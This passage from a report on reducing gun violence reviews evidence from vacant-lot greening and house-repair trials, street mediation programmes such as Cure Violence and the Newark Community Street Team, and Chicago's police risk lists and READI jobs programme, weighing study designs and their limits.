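The evidence for repairs is much stronger in Philadelphia, which had about 40,000 vacant properties in 2010. In *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land*, Branas, South and colleagues (2018) randomly selected 541 vacant lots, grouped them into 110 clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to one of three conditions.

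On some lots, contractors cleared the rubbish, levelled the ground, planted grass and a few trees, and put up a wooden fence about a metre high, with openings so that residents could use the land. On other lots they only removed rubbish and kept the land tidy, and on the rest they did nothing. Greening cost about $5 per square metre and then $0.50 for maintenance, so restoring a 100-square-metre lot would cost about $500.

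The work took place in April and May 2013. Branas and colleagues compared police records from the 18 months before and after it, and interviewed 445 people who lived nearby. They estimated these reductions in gun assaults:

| Comparison with untreated lots | All neighbourhoods | Neighbourhoods below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Greening, as assigned | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Greening or cleaning, as assigned | 4.5% | 10.3% |
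| Greening, adjusted | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Greening or cleaning, adjusted | 12.3% | 29.1% |

The adjustment was necessary because some treated lots deteriorated again and some untreated ones improved. Suppose 80% of the lots assigned to treatment were in good condition afterwards, but so were 45% of the others. Random assignment would then have changed the condition of only 35% of the lots. If that produced a 10.3% reduction in gun assaults, the reduction from improving a lot would be about 10.3 / 0.35, or 29%.

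The study's abstract reports only the 29.1% reduction in gun violence. That is a reasonable estimate of what well-kept lots can achieve in poor neighbourhoods, but a city that lets some of its lots become overgrown again should expect a smaller reduction. Branas and colleagues suggest that extending the work to all of Philadelphia could prevent more than 350 shootings a year, based on a 29% reduction. Using their 12.3% estimate for all neighbourhoods, the number would be about 150.

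Burglary fell as well, but robbery, theft and drug crime did not change significantly. The researchers found no sign that crime had moved to surrounding streets.

### Fear and daily life near the lots

Across the city, people living near greened lots became 58% less likely than those near untreated lots to report staying indoors because of safety concerns. They also reported 76% more relaxing and socializing outside. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction in staying indoors could be as small as 3%.

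In the poorest neighbourhoods, where gun violence fell most, the evidence on fear is weaker. The estimated fall in people staying indoors was 71%, but the plausible range runs from a 93% decrease to a 17% increase. Residents did report that neighbours watched out for one another more after greening, but this was the only one of six survey measures to change significantly in those areas, so it could be a chance result.

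Researchers who spent time in two of the neighbourhoods found that drug sellers preferred to work in front of vacant land because people chased them away from occupied homes. Police and residents often said that dealers hid guns in the weeds, but young people in the poorer neighbourhood considered a gun too valuable to leave there. They were more likely to hide one in a car parked beside the lot, where they could watch it. Greening may therefore prevent shootings more by bringing neighbours outside, which discourages sellers, than by removing hiding places for guns.

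### Repairing abandoned houses

A second Philadelphia trial tested repairs to abandoned houses. *Effect of Abandoned Housing Interventions on Gun Violence* (2023) covers 258 houses in 63 clusters, mostly in Black neighbourhoods with many low-income households. Between August 2018 and March 2019, workers fitted some houses with working doors and windows and cleared rubbish and weeds. At a second group, they only cleared rubbish and weeds, and they left a third group alone.

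Gun violence rose around all three groups of houses, but it rose least around the repaired ones. Gun assaults there were 13% lower than around the untreated houses, and weapons offences were 8% lower. Shootings were 7% lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Clearing rubbish and weeds without repairing the house had no significant effect on gun violence.

The repairs did not make residents feel safer or spend more time outside. However, the researchers re-interviewed only 172 of the original 301 participants, so the survey could have missed a modest change. The three groups also differed somewhat before the work began, so the results are less certain than random assignment would normally make them.

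Fitting a door and a few windows to an empty house may reduce shootings without changing how people feel about the street. The house is still empty, and residents may not know that there would otherwise have been more gun violence nearby. Greening a vacant lot, by contrast, gives people somewhere to sit.

### Evidence from other cities

The review *The Impact of Green Space on Violent Crime in Urban Environments* found 12 studies of community gardens and the greening of vacant lots, all of which linked these projects to less crime. Several of the studies came from the same Philadelphia researchers, and some only compared crime before and after the work. Some disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

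*Examining the effectiveness of place-based interventions to improve public health* reports a weaker result from one high-quality study, in which residents felt significantly safer near greened lots but the decreases in total crime and gun assaults were not statistically significant.

New Orleans has run a larger trial of both kinds of repair in 23 neighbourhoods with high rates of violent crime. Such work can be hard to carry out. *Building a Culture of Health Through the Built Environment*, which uses the trial to study residents' attitudes to health, reports that the researchers submitted 567 properties to the city for approval, but workers initially treated only 296 of them.

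In Dallas, the non-profit Child Poverty Action Lab used risk terrain modeling to identify a vacant car park at the centre of violent crime in one part of the city. Local groups turned it into a plaza with summer camps and community events. Minster reports that crime in the area was 23% lower in 2021 than in 2019, compared with a 5% fall across Dallas, and that arrests fell by 59%. But the Lab picked the car park because crime there was unusually high, so some of the fall might have happened without the plaza.

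### Neighbourhood watch and local non-profits

Residents can also organize a neighbourhood watch, in which they look out for suspicious activity and report it to the police. Trevor Bennett, Katy Holloway and David Farrington combined 18 evaluations in *The Effectiveness of Neighborhood Watch* (2008) and found that crime was 16% to 26% lower in areas with a watch than in comparison areas.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because residents who start a watch may already be better organized than people elsewhere. Watch members may also report more crime, which would hide part of any real reduction. National Civic League's *Newark, New Jersey* argues that watches and community meetings do not produce lasting results by themselves, but this is a policy judgement rather than a trial result.

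The best-known study of local non-profits and crime is *Community and the Crime Decline* (2017) by Patrick Sharkey, Gerard Torrats-Espinosa and Delaram Takyar. They followed 264 American cities for about 20 years and estimated that every ten additional organizations per 100,000 residents working on crime and community life reduced the murder rate by 9%. In a city of 100,000 people with 20 murders a year, that would be about two fewer murders.

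People often start such organizations because crime is rising, so a simple comparison could make the groups look useless or harmful. Sharkey and his colleagues therefore used the growth of non-profits in unrelated fields, such as the arts and medical research, to predict where community groups would grow for reasons other than crime. This method works only if growth in those fields does not coincide with other changes that reduce crime. A city that is becoming richer, for example, might gain both theatres and jobs, and the jobs might reduce crime. The study also cannot show which kinds of community group are worth funding.

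### Who chooses the problem

Residents may be more willing to accept a forecast if they help decide what to do about it. In Newark, a local arts organization has invited school students to discuss crime trends and describe their own experiences. But the collaborative also includes companies and public agencies. Community-based organizations made up 45.5% of its partners in May 2024. Its early members included property developers, according to *Data-informed community engagement* (2021), and developers may not want the same changes as tenants.

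Funders also influence the choice. The federal programme that supports the collaborative is for places with a sharp rise in less serious crime, but residents there may worry more about shootings. A third of the grant was to go to three local organizations, which gives them some power to act on their own priorities.

Even a supportive project can burden someone. If members decide that a corner store attracts fights, the city might send inspectors, and the owner might have to pay for changes or close. Closing would also hurt the people who buy their meals there.

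### Help from groups that work with the police

Working with the police can help a community group, but it may also make residents wary. The collaborative's federal grant describes a "coordinated response" by community groups and law enforcement. Newark residents have reason to be wary, because a Justice Department investigation found that the city's police had routinely violated people's rights.

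Information about places carries less risk than information about people. A group can report a dark stairwell at a meeting without naming anyone who sits there. The risk grows when the same organizations keep records about their clients. According to the National League of Cities' *Democratizing Safety in Newark* (2025), the Brick City Peace Collective, a network of Newark violence-prevention groups that receives crime analysis from the collaborative, uses shared case-management software to refer people between services.

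According to What Works Cities, a programme that promotes the use of data in city government, Newark police can use a shared platform to alert support workers when a crime victim may need mental health care. If police could also read the support workers' notes, a teenager who told a counsellor about a gun might be investigated, and others would stop talking to counsellors. A city can reduce this danger by giving police only counts and locations, and by telling residents exactly what each organization shares.

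### Rents and displacement

Repairs could also push people out by making an area more expensive. *A Difference-In-Differences Study of the Effects of a New Abandoned Building Remediation* cites an estimate that vacant properties reduce property values by 6.5% across Philadelphia and by as much as 20% in some neighbourhoods. Reversing that loss would benefit homeowners but might raise rents for tenants.

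Branas and colleagues cite earlier research on the same greening programme, which found that property taxes did not rise and that developers built on fewer than 5% of the restored lots. Philadelphia also limited property tax increases for long-standing residents during the trial. This offers some reassurance, but none of the evidence covers rents, and a limit on property tax protects owners more directly than tenants.

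Residents' views of the greening depended on conditions in their neighbourhood. In a poor neighbourhood where property values had fallen, almost all interviewees welcomed it. In one that was developing quickly, some residents were hostile to it, amid racial tension and anger about renovations and rising taxes. A simple lawn with a low fence is less likely to attract wealthy newcomers than an expensive park, but a city that greens lots in a rapidly changing area may also need to protect tenants there.

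## Mediating disputes before they turn violent

Some cities pay street mediators, also called violence interrupters, to step into disputes before anyone fires a gun. Repairing houses or greening lots may make a street safer over months or years, but it will not settle an immediate dispute between two groups of young men. Street mediation is part of community violence intervention, a field that also includes mentoring and support for shooting victims in hospital.

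The best-known model is Cure Violence, which the physician Gary Slutkin launched in Chicago in 1999 under the name CeaseFire. He treated violence somewhat like an infectious disease, as something that spreads from person to person and that trained workers can interrupt.

### What street mediators do

*Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?* (Avram, Koepcke and colleagues, 2024) describes how New York City officials look for areas with high rates of gun violence and hire a community organization in each one. Each organization's staff cover an area drawn around a cluster of shootings. Crime records help officials choose the area, but the workers then learn about disputes from people they know. Many of the workers grew up nearby, and many have been in prison or in a gang, so people at risk of violence are more likely to listen to them.

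The workers also pick out individuals. One New York programme classed people as high-risk if they met most of seven criteria, such as being aged 16 to 25, having recently left prison, having recently been shot, or carrying a weapon. This is in effect a person-based forecast made by hand, but the person identified gets a mentor. An outreach worker typically had 5 to 15 clients and spent about 20 hours alone with each.

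In an invented example, someone shoots a 20-year-old in the leg outside a shop. The victim's cousin phones a mediator she knows, who goes to the hospital and learns that the shooting was about a $300 debt and that two of the victim's friends are looking for a gun. The mediator persuades the friends to wait a day. A colleague who knows the other group carries messages between the two sides, so they never have to meet. One side agrees to pay the debt and the other agrees not to retaliate. The team finds the victim somewhere else to stay for a month, arranges counselling and keeps checking on both groups. The police can still arrest the shooter, because the agreement doesn't cover the shooting itself.

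Mediators in Oakland took similar first steps. Between July 2022 and June 2024, they responded to 82% of the shootings they were notified of, assessed the risk of retaliation and tried to reduce it, according to an evaluation for the City of Oakland (2024). Programmes also connect people with housing, drug treatment or work. In Chicago, for example, outreach workers refer men to a jobs programme.

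Workers in the New York programme judged 60% of the conflicts they mediated to be completely resolved and 30% temporarily resolved. It is hard to know how many would have ended in a shooting. The workers thought that half were "very likely" to have led to gun violence, but figures from St. Louis suggest a much lower share. Cure Violence Global's *Evaluations, Studies, and Reports on the Cure Violence Approach* (2025), a list compiled by the organization behind the model, credits the St. Louis programme with interrupting 390 conflicts and preventing 12 shootings, or roughly one for every 30 conflicts.

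### The Newark Community Street Team

Newark's main mediation programme, the Newark Community Street Team, began in 2014 and works mostly in the city's South and West Wards. The National League of Cities reports that the team employs 39 mediators and outreach workers, who respond to hundreds of dispatches a year after referrals from residents or the police. Since 2020 the team has helped 122 people move away from dangerous surroundings. William Latimore, a leading member who had spent 14 years in prison, told CBS News that he was working on about seven conflicts at the time. The team also works with the local network that receives Newark's shared crime analysis.

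In February 2026 the team presented a two-year evaluation led by Jorja Leap and Todd Franke of the University of California, Los Angeles. UCLA Luskin, the university's school of public affairs, describes the findings as "rigorous evidence" that this kind of work can significantly reduce violent crime, and reports that residents felt safer. But its summary does not identify a comparison group or give the size of any reduction in crime, so readers cannot tell whether violence fell more in the team's areas than it would have without the team.

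The summary also notes that homicides in Newark are at a 70-year low. The city had 31 in 2025, the fewest since 1953, according to WABC's *Officials in Newark release crime data that shows overall decline for 2025* (2025). That is down from 94 in 2016, but the team had already been working for about two years by then. News 12 reported that when Mayor Ras Baraka presented the 2025 figures, he gave much of the credit to better police strategies, technology and training, and also thanked the violence prevention groups. Crime was falling in much of the country too. *Why is Crime Falling?* (Lartey, 2026) reports that experts attribute the national decline to recovery from the pandemic, community programmes and targeted policing.

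Leap said the team sent out more mediators as soon as violence rose. This is sensible, but it makes their effect hard to measure. Violence often returns to its usual level after a bad month even without mediators, so those who arrive during one can appear to have reduced it. Comparing staffing and violence within the same month would instead make mediators appear to increase violence, because the months with the most mediators would also be the most violent.

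The evaluation also had a funder with an interest in the result. The university received $500,000 for it from the Ford Foundation and the Community Based Public Safety Collective, which hosted the presentation with the street team. Ford Foundation's *For an outcome evaluation of the Newark Community Street Team* lists a $450,000 grant to the Collective, so most of the money probably passed through an organization that supports the programme. The findings may still be correct, but this funding makes a clear comparison group more important.

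An earlier study by the same university, the UCLA Social Justice Research Partnership's *Newark Community Street Team Narrative Evaluation*, does not fill the gap. Its purpose was "to tell the story" of the programme, and the researchers left systematic analysis of crime data for later.

### Better evidence from New York and Baltimore

In the largest study of Cure Violence, Avram and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare 28 New York police precincts that got a programme between 2012 and 2021 with 48 that did not. Shootings fell by 14% more in the precincts with a programme. The reduction appeared in the first year and lasted, and nearby precincts seemed to benefit too.

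The researchers had data from 2006 onwards, so one unusually violent year before a programme opened would have had limited influence on the result. The programmes also started at different times across all five boroughs, which makes it less likely that a local event explains the reduction. However, the city offered legal aid, therapy and help with employment through the same network, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of these services from those of mediation.

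Avram and colleagues estimate that the programmes prevented about 1,300 shootings by the end of 2023 and produced benefits worth 6.5 times their cost. Their figures imply a cost of about $340,000 for each shooting prevented. All four researchers worked for the New York City Council, which had helped bring Cure Violence to the city, although they say that nobody else at the council had editorial control.

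Baltimore's version, Safe Streets, opened in 11 neighbourhoods between 2007 and 2021, and researchers have disagreed about its effects. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* cites a study by Buggs and colleagues that found no sustained reduction in homicides or non-fatal shootings. In written testimony to Maryland legislators, Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University said his team's earlier work had also found no effect. With newer data, six more sites and a more precise method, the team estimated that both homicides and non-fatal shootings fell by about 20%.

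The Baltimore Banner gives the average reductions in the finished report as 16% to 23%. Homicides fell most during the older sites' first four years. The newer sites reduced non-fatal shootings but had no significant effect on homicides. The later estimates are probably better than the earlier ones, but the result depends so much on the method and the period that it is less secure than New York's.

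### Disappointing results elsewhere

Webster found worse results in Washington, DC, where he and Joseph Richardson of the University of Maryland evaluated two city programmes with data from 2018 to mid-2025. The Washington Sun, quoted by Knighton (2026) in *D.C. Violence Prevention Program Associated with Increase in Shootings*, reports that one programme was associated with slightly more gun deaths in certain neighbourhoods. The programmes did not appear to have contributed to the city's recent fall in killings. Webster had reported benefits in Baltimore, so opposition to such programmes is unlikely to explain these findings.

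Webster called the approach in Washington "fundamentally flawed". According to Knighton, the programme assumed that gang leaders were ordering shootings, although much of the violence had little to do with such orders. If so, a mediator could reach an agreement with a supposed leader without ever speaking to the person with the gun. The D.C. Auditor (2022) had already found that mediators at one city office were spread too thin and had not consistently built strong ties with community leaders.

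Outreach might also strengthen the groups it tries to calm. In a randomized trial in Denver, gang members who worked with outreach workers and a support team were less likely than the control group to report committing violence. But they were more likely to call themselves gang members, and court records showed no difference in arrests.

In Chicago, Ross and colleagues found that people in an outreach programme were no less likely than others to be shot. Those who completed it were 73% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. The second result may partly reflect who completes such programmes, since someone already trying to leave a gang has more reason to keep turning up.

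WTTW News' *Community Violence Intervention Investments Have Helped Reverse Chicago’s Shooting, Homicide Trends* describes a more favourable report, which links greater public investment in violence intervention in Chicago to continued declines in shootings. But this investment went to the communities with the most gun violence, where shootings might have fallen furthest anyway.

Research on Cure Violence has had mixed results. *Adapting Cure Violence for Southwest Philadelphia* cites a review of 20 studies that measured violence. Five found that the programme worked, ten found reductions in some neighbourhoods but not others, and five found no effect or more violence. The list from Cure Violence Global is more favourable. It includes a 75% fall in killings in Charlotte, North Carolina, where shootings fell by only 4.5%. Small areas have so few killings that a fall from four to one would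 be a 75% reduction.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the studies covered only a few sites. If mediation reduces shootings by 14%, a neighbourhood that would have had ten in a year will have between eight and nine, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To detect it by the usual standard of two standard errors, researchers would need roughly 380 shootings in the comparison areas and 330 in the areas with mediators. With one neighbourhood of this size in each group, that would take almost 40 years. Small studies would therefore produce mixed results even if every programme worked equally well.

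Some programmes work better than others, though. *Community-Based Efforts to Reduce Violence*, a review of how cities have run Cure Violence, describes sites with too few staff, overextended workers and little money to help participants. Some workers also struggled to mediate conflicts over large sums of money. In Baltimore, two neighbourhoods that were meant to have a programme lacked a strong community organization to run it. Losing one experienced mediator could set a programme back by months where the work depends on personal trust.

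Avram and colleagues argue that researchers should judge mediation by its average effect across many sites, because some sites will always be better run than others. This makes sense for a city deciding whether to fund mediation at all, but closing a particular site is a decision that needs other information, such as how many posts are vacant and how quickly workers respond to a shooting.

Other programmes in the same areas complicate the comparison. Baltimore also uses focused deterrence, in which police and community partners offer help to members of violent groups and warn them that further shootings will bring arrests. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Baltimore's homicide rate was about 25% lower than the experience of other large cities would predict, and links this to the expansion of focused deterrence. Crediting Safe Streets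 with the same citywide fall would count some prevented killings twice.

Overlapping programmes were also a problem in an earlier federal project in five cities. According to the John Jay Research and Evaluation Center's *Street by Street* (2016), a rigorous comparison was impossible because the cities used different strategies, lacked detailed local data on violence and had other services and police operations in the same areas. In Newark, for example, the police had already introduced a strategy based on focused deterrence.

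### Trust, danger and misconduct

Mediation spares residents the stops and searches that can come with patrols, but it depends on people telling workers about crimes that have happened or may be about to happen. A worker suspected of informing the police would lose people's trust and could be in danger. Cure Violence staff therefore work separately from the police and remove names from their records. *Cure Violence* (2014) describes the model as independent of law enforcement "while hopefully not undermining" it.

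Newark's team is less separate from the police, because it takes referrals from them and stays in contact with them. This helps mediators reach a shooting quickly, but they have to convince residents that they don't pass information to the police. Under a strict rule of silence, a worker who knows that someone plans to shoot a particular person, and cannot talk him out of it, may have to choose between keeping a confidence and warning the victim or the police. Programmes should decide in advance what workers will do in such a case, and tell participants.

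The work is dangerous because mediators, who have no weapons or police protection, approach people who may be armed and angry. This has made it hard for Baltimore to find staff. Hiring people with criminal histories gives programmes access that social workers often lack, but some workers have returned to crime. Avram and colleagues cite reporting that programmes in Baltimore and Louisville were suspended, defunded or closed as a result.

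Closing a site protects the programme's reputation but also takes mediators away from residents who did nothing wrong. A city could instead suspend the worker and, if managers had ignored warnings, give the contract to another organization. Politicians need oversight too. In 2024, prosecutors in Washington charged two city officials, one of them a council member, with bribery over violence intervention grants.

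### Disputes between neighbours

Community mediation centres deal with quarrels that seldom involve guns, such as arguments about noise, parking or a shared fence. Trained volunteers meet both sides and help them negotiate an agreement, which neither has to accept. The volunteers must be impartial but do not need experience of street life.

There is little good evidence on whether these centres reduce crime, and findings about street mediators do not apply to them. How often the police return to the same households would be a better measure than the number of signed agreements, which does not show whether the trouble stopped. But neighbours willing to meet may be less likely to call the police again even without a mediator. Researchers could account for this by randomly assigning willing neighbours to immediate or delayed mediation and comparing the two groups.

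Some programmes combine the two approaches. Since 2021, Newark's street team has trained more than 100 residents as "Community Sentinels", volunteers who respond to minor problems such as loitering and school disputes. In Oakland, Roots Community Health started "peace committees" in June 2026, in which residents and paid professionals mediate disputes outside the criminal justice system, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Oakland launches community-based violence prevention program* (2026).

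### Federal funding in 2025 and 2026

The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a 2022 gun safety law, provided $250 million for violence intervention grants through 2026 (The Trace, 2025). In April 2025 the Justice Department ended 69 of its 145 violence intervention grants. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the 69 grants were worth $158 million, more than half of the total.

These were part of a larger set of cuts. Solomon and Pearl (2025), in *DOJ Funding Update*, count 373 terminated grants for policing, victim support and other work, initially worth about $820 million. Recipients had already spent some of the money, so the government took back about $500 million. If the violence intervention programmes had spent a typical share of their grants, they lost a little under $100 million they had been expecting.

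Attorney General Pam Bondi said the department was cutting "wasteful grants", according to Michigan Public (2025). The mixed research gives a government some reason to choose carefully which programmes it funds. But ending nearly half of the grants at once, partway through, also makes it harder to find out which programmes work. The Marshall Project (2025) found that the department also cut some support for the police, including a grant that helped rural agencies carry out plans to reduce violence.

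The cuts disrupted work that groups had already planned. Everytown's *After the Trump Administration’s CVI Federal Funding Cuts, Where Are We Now?* reports that Youth Alive had to limit its plans to add mediators to its hospital programme for shooting victims. In January 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that anti-violence groups in Philadelphia had lost federal money and expected to lose more that year. By October, according to the Washington Sun, the federal funding that began under President Biden had run out.

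Cities that pay for mediation themselves are less exposed to such decisions. Since 2020 Newark has set aside 5% of its police budget, roughly $12 million a year, for an office of violence prevention and trauma recovery, according to the National League of Cities. In 2021 it also committed $18 million in federal pandemic aid to violence prevention, but that money was meant to last only three years.

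## Two uses of risk lists in Chicago: police visits and paid work

Street mediators decide whom to help from what they hear in the neighbourhood, but two Chicago programmes used police records to identify individuals. The police department listed people it thought likely to be involved in a shooting and sent officers to visit them. A group of non-profits later used a similar forecast, along with other methods, to find men and offer them a job and therapy. Both programmes forecast which people were in danger, whereas the patrol trials in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh forecast where crime was likely.

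### The first Strategic Subject List

Chicago police began using person-based risk scores in 2012. The first version of their Strategic Subject List contained 426 names when the department sent it to district commanders in March 2013. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated that version for RAND, which also ran the Shreveport evaluation.

The model identified people whom police had arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. It also counted more distant links. If police had arrested Adam with Ben, and Ben with Carl, and Carl was later killed, Adam had one distant link. The model added up five years of such links, gave recent ones more weight, and estimated how many times more likely each person was to be killed than a member of the general public. Some estimates ran into the thousands, which the developers considered unreliable, so they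 capped the score at "500+". The first list was therefore a forecast of victims, although officers often treated the people on it as suspects.

Headquarters gave commanders almost no instructions about what to do with the names. In seven of the 22 districts, commanders assigned officers to contact listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to approach listed people if they noticed them, and the other five districts did some of both. In one district, the commander or a deputy went on visits with a worker from a non-profit that arranged services, but that district had less than 5% of the names.

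The researchers compared the listed people with people the department had left off the list who had similar scores and arrest histories. Over the next year, both groups were about equally likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide, but the listed people were 39% more likely to have recorded contact with the police. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall, but they were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

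That last figure is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the matched group. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, they searched the list for possible suspects. This may have helped them catch shooters, but it may also have led them to investigate listed people more closely than others. The study does not report how many of the nine were convicted.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since only three listed people were killed that year. Those three were fewer than 1% of the city's 405 homicide victims, so even a perfect response to the list could have prevented very few deaths. Although a listed person was 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, the chance of being killed that year was still below 1%.

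### A score for almost everyone arrested

Later versions covered far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The model now predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. According to the R Street Institute, it gave a score from 0 to 500 to everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, including for minor offences.

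The fifth version used a person's age at their latest arrest, how often they had been a victim of a shooting or serious assault, and their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs. It also used gang affiliation and whether their involvement in crime was rising. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got no score, because the police had no identification number for victims. The list could therefore leave out the people who most clearly needed protection.

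The inspector general found the scores unreliable. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score. The model also counted arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal. One district commander guessed that about 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed only 16.3% as members.

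Police used the scores to guide visits meant to connect people with social services, but a person who had been visited could face tougher charges if police arrested them again. District commanders could also consider the score when choosing repeat offenders for stricter prosecution. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and some scores reached prosecutors, the county sheriff and the mayor's office, but nobody checked how they were used.

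Such a score also reveals little about what would make someone safer. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that debates about risk scores focus too much on accuracy and bias and too little on purpose. Age and past arrests may predict violence well, but nobody can change them. The researchers would rather use data to find causes that a programme can act on, such as addiction or unemployment.

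The department received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models and ended the programme on 1 November 2019. When RAND's evaluation of the first version came out, the police were already using the fifth, and neither RAND nor the department evaluated the second to fifth versions. The first version's poor results are therefore weak evidence about whether the later scores prevented any shootings.

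### READI Chicago

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago) began in August 2017, after the city's homicide rate rose 60% in a year. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty non-profit, ran it with local organizations in five neighbourhoods that had 9% of Chicago's residents and 32% of its homicides.

Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, describe three ways in which men entered the study:

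- An algorithm used police records to find men likely to be arrested for, or become victims of, a violent gun crime in the next 18 months.
- Outreach workers named men they believed to be at the highest risk.
- Staff screened men who were leaving jail or prison, or were on parole.

The researchers then randomly assigned 2,456 men either to an offer of a place or to a control group, whose members could still look for help elsewhere. The offer was for 18 months of paid work, up to 29.5 hours a week. Men started at $11 an hour in jobs such as cleaning parks or packing meals for food pantries, and could move up to better-paid work. Staff drove them to the sites because travelling across the city could be dangerous for them.

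To keep the job, participants had to attend group cognitive behavioural therapy three mornings a week. This therapy teaches people to notice their automatic thoughts and practise responding differently. For example, a man who takes a stranger's stare as a threat might practise pausing and thinking of other explanations. Outreach workers also helped participants with housing, legal trouble and active disputes.

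### Results of the trial

The men were in far more danger than most people in their neighbourhoods. In the final version of the study, Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues (2023) report 11 shooting and homicide victimizations for every 100 men in the control group over 20 months. That was 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan and 2.7 times the rate for other men aged 18 to 34 in the same neighbourhoods. Fifty-five percent of the men offered a place started the programme.

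The main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was an index that gave equal weight to three measures of serious violence. READI had no statistically significant effect on it. The estimates for the separate measures point in different directions:

| Measure | Change per 100 participants | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting and homicide victimizations | 1.3 fewer | −12% |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 2.2 fewer | −65% |
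| Arrests for other serious violent crimes | 0.6 more | +11% |

The changes in victimizations and in other violent crime could easily be due to chance. The fall in arrests for shootings and homicides is harder to attribute to chance, but it amounts to only about 15 fewer arrests among some 675 participants. Tested alone, it has a p-value of 0.05, which is borderline. Testing three measures gives three chances of a lucky result, and adjusting for this raises the p-value to 0.13. If READI had changed nothing, at least one of the three measures would still show a result this strong about 13% of the time.

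Arrests also miss most non-fatal shootings: Chicago police made an arrest in only 5% of them in 2016. This should make an effect harder to detect without favouring either group in the trial. The fall was in shootings and homicides committed at weekends, which suggests that READI did more than keep men busy during working hours.

Bhatt and colleagues estimate that the programme saved society $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, or 4 to 18 times its cost. Unlike the main outcome, this result is statistically significant (p = 0.03), because it gives shootings and killings much more weight than other violence. That weighting is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a few events and on the money value placed on a life. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, a summary by one of the trial's funders, stresses that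 there was no significant effect on serious violence overall.

The READI trial does not show that a job prevents more shootings than a police visit, because nobody assigned similar men to one or the other. RAND studied an earlier list and did not use random assignment. The pandemic interrupted READI's work and therapy in March 2020, so an uninterrupted programme might have had a larger effect than the trial found.

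### What outreach workers know

The results were much better for men whom outreach workers had referred. Among those who took part, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimizations by 43%. After adjustment for multiple tests, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.08, so the evidence is stronger for arrests than for victimizations. The other two routes showed no significant effect. Only 37% of the men chosen by the algorithm started the programme, compared with 78% of those referred by outreach workers, so any effect on the men chosen by the algorithm was harder to detect.

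Outreach workers seem to know about dangers that do not appear in police records. From the records alone, the researchers expected 9% of the men referred by outreach workers to be involved in gun violence, compared with 14% of the men chosen by the algorithm. In the control group, the two sets of men had similar rates. An outreach worker may hear that a man's friend was shot last night, or that he has fallen out with someone who carries a gun, long before either fact could affect a risk score. For 231 men, there was no score because they had had too little recent contact with the police.

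The workers also knew whom they could find and who might turn up. They told researchers that they looked for men who were "ready" and passed over some who were set on revenge, preferred selling drugs or were afraid to leave their block. Many men in this situation trust very few people. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) includes an interview with a former participant who had become so suspicious after being shot that he avoided almost everyone. Such a man is unlikely to accept an offer from a stranger who has his name on a list.

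However, the reductions were concentrated among men whom outreach workers had referred and the algorithm also placed in the riskier half, so the workers' knowledge does not fully explain the better results. Most of the workers' referrals were not in that half, and high-scoring men chosen only by the algorithm showed no similar benefit. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that human judgement and the algorithm may work best together, although the groups were too small to be sure. The workers may also have found other help for lower-risk men in the control group, which would hide any benefit of READI.

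### Which mistakes matter

Any list of people at risk of being involved in a shooting includes some who would not have been involved anyway (false positives) and leaves out some who will be (false negatives). Saunders and colleagues point out that how much each mistake matters depends on what happens to the people on the list.

Suppose that 10 of 100 people will be involved in a shooting in the next 18 months unless someone intervenes. A city can list the 20 people with the highest scores or the top 40:

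| | 20 people listed | 40 people listed |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the list finds | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 14 | 31 |
| Missed cases | 4 | 1 |

If the response is a police visit, police using the longer list will visit 17 more people who were not going to be involved in a shooting. Some will only be embarrassed, but others may be searched, or become suspects the next time someone fires a gun nearby. The police will also reach three more people at risk, but those three benefit only if the visits prevent shootings.

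If the response is an offer of a job and therapy, the same 17 people can refuse it, and it may help them in other ways. The main drawback is the expense. Based on READI's figures, each participant costs about $46,000, so 20 more places would cost roughly $920,000 if everyone accepted. Missing someone in danger is now the more serious mistake, because he goes without help that might have kept him alive.

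A simple rule describes the choice. Let p be the chance that a person will be involved in a shooting, B the benefit of reaching someone who would be, and H the harm or cost of intervening with someone who would not. The city should act when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

If a needless visit does as much harm as a useful one does good, the city should visit only people whose risk is above 50%. If useful action does nine times as much good as needless action does harm, the city should act whenever the risk is above 10%. About 16% of READI's control group were arrested for, or became victims of, a violent gun crime within 18 months. A risk of 16% would justify acting in the second case but not the first. If acting does no good even for people who are at risk, the city should not act, however accurate the forecast.

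False alarms matter even when the response is helpful, because budgets are limited. If a programme has only 20 places, each place given to a man who was never in danger is unavailable to a man who is. An accurate forecast is therefore still valuable, because it helps direct places to the people who need them most.

### Choosing people for social services in Los Angeles

The City Attorney's Office in Los Angeles faced this kind of shortage. Its staff wanted to offer treatment or other services instead of ordinary sentences to people who kept returning to court for minor offences. Each plan took a long time to prepare, and cases moved too fast for staff to start after an arrest. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) built a model to predict who would return within six months, so that staff could prepare the plans in advance.

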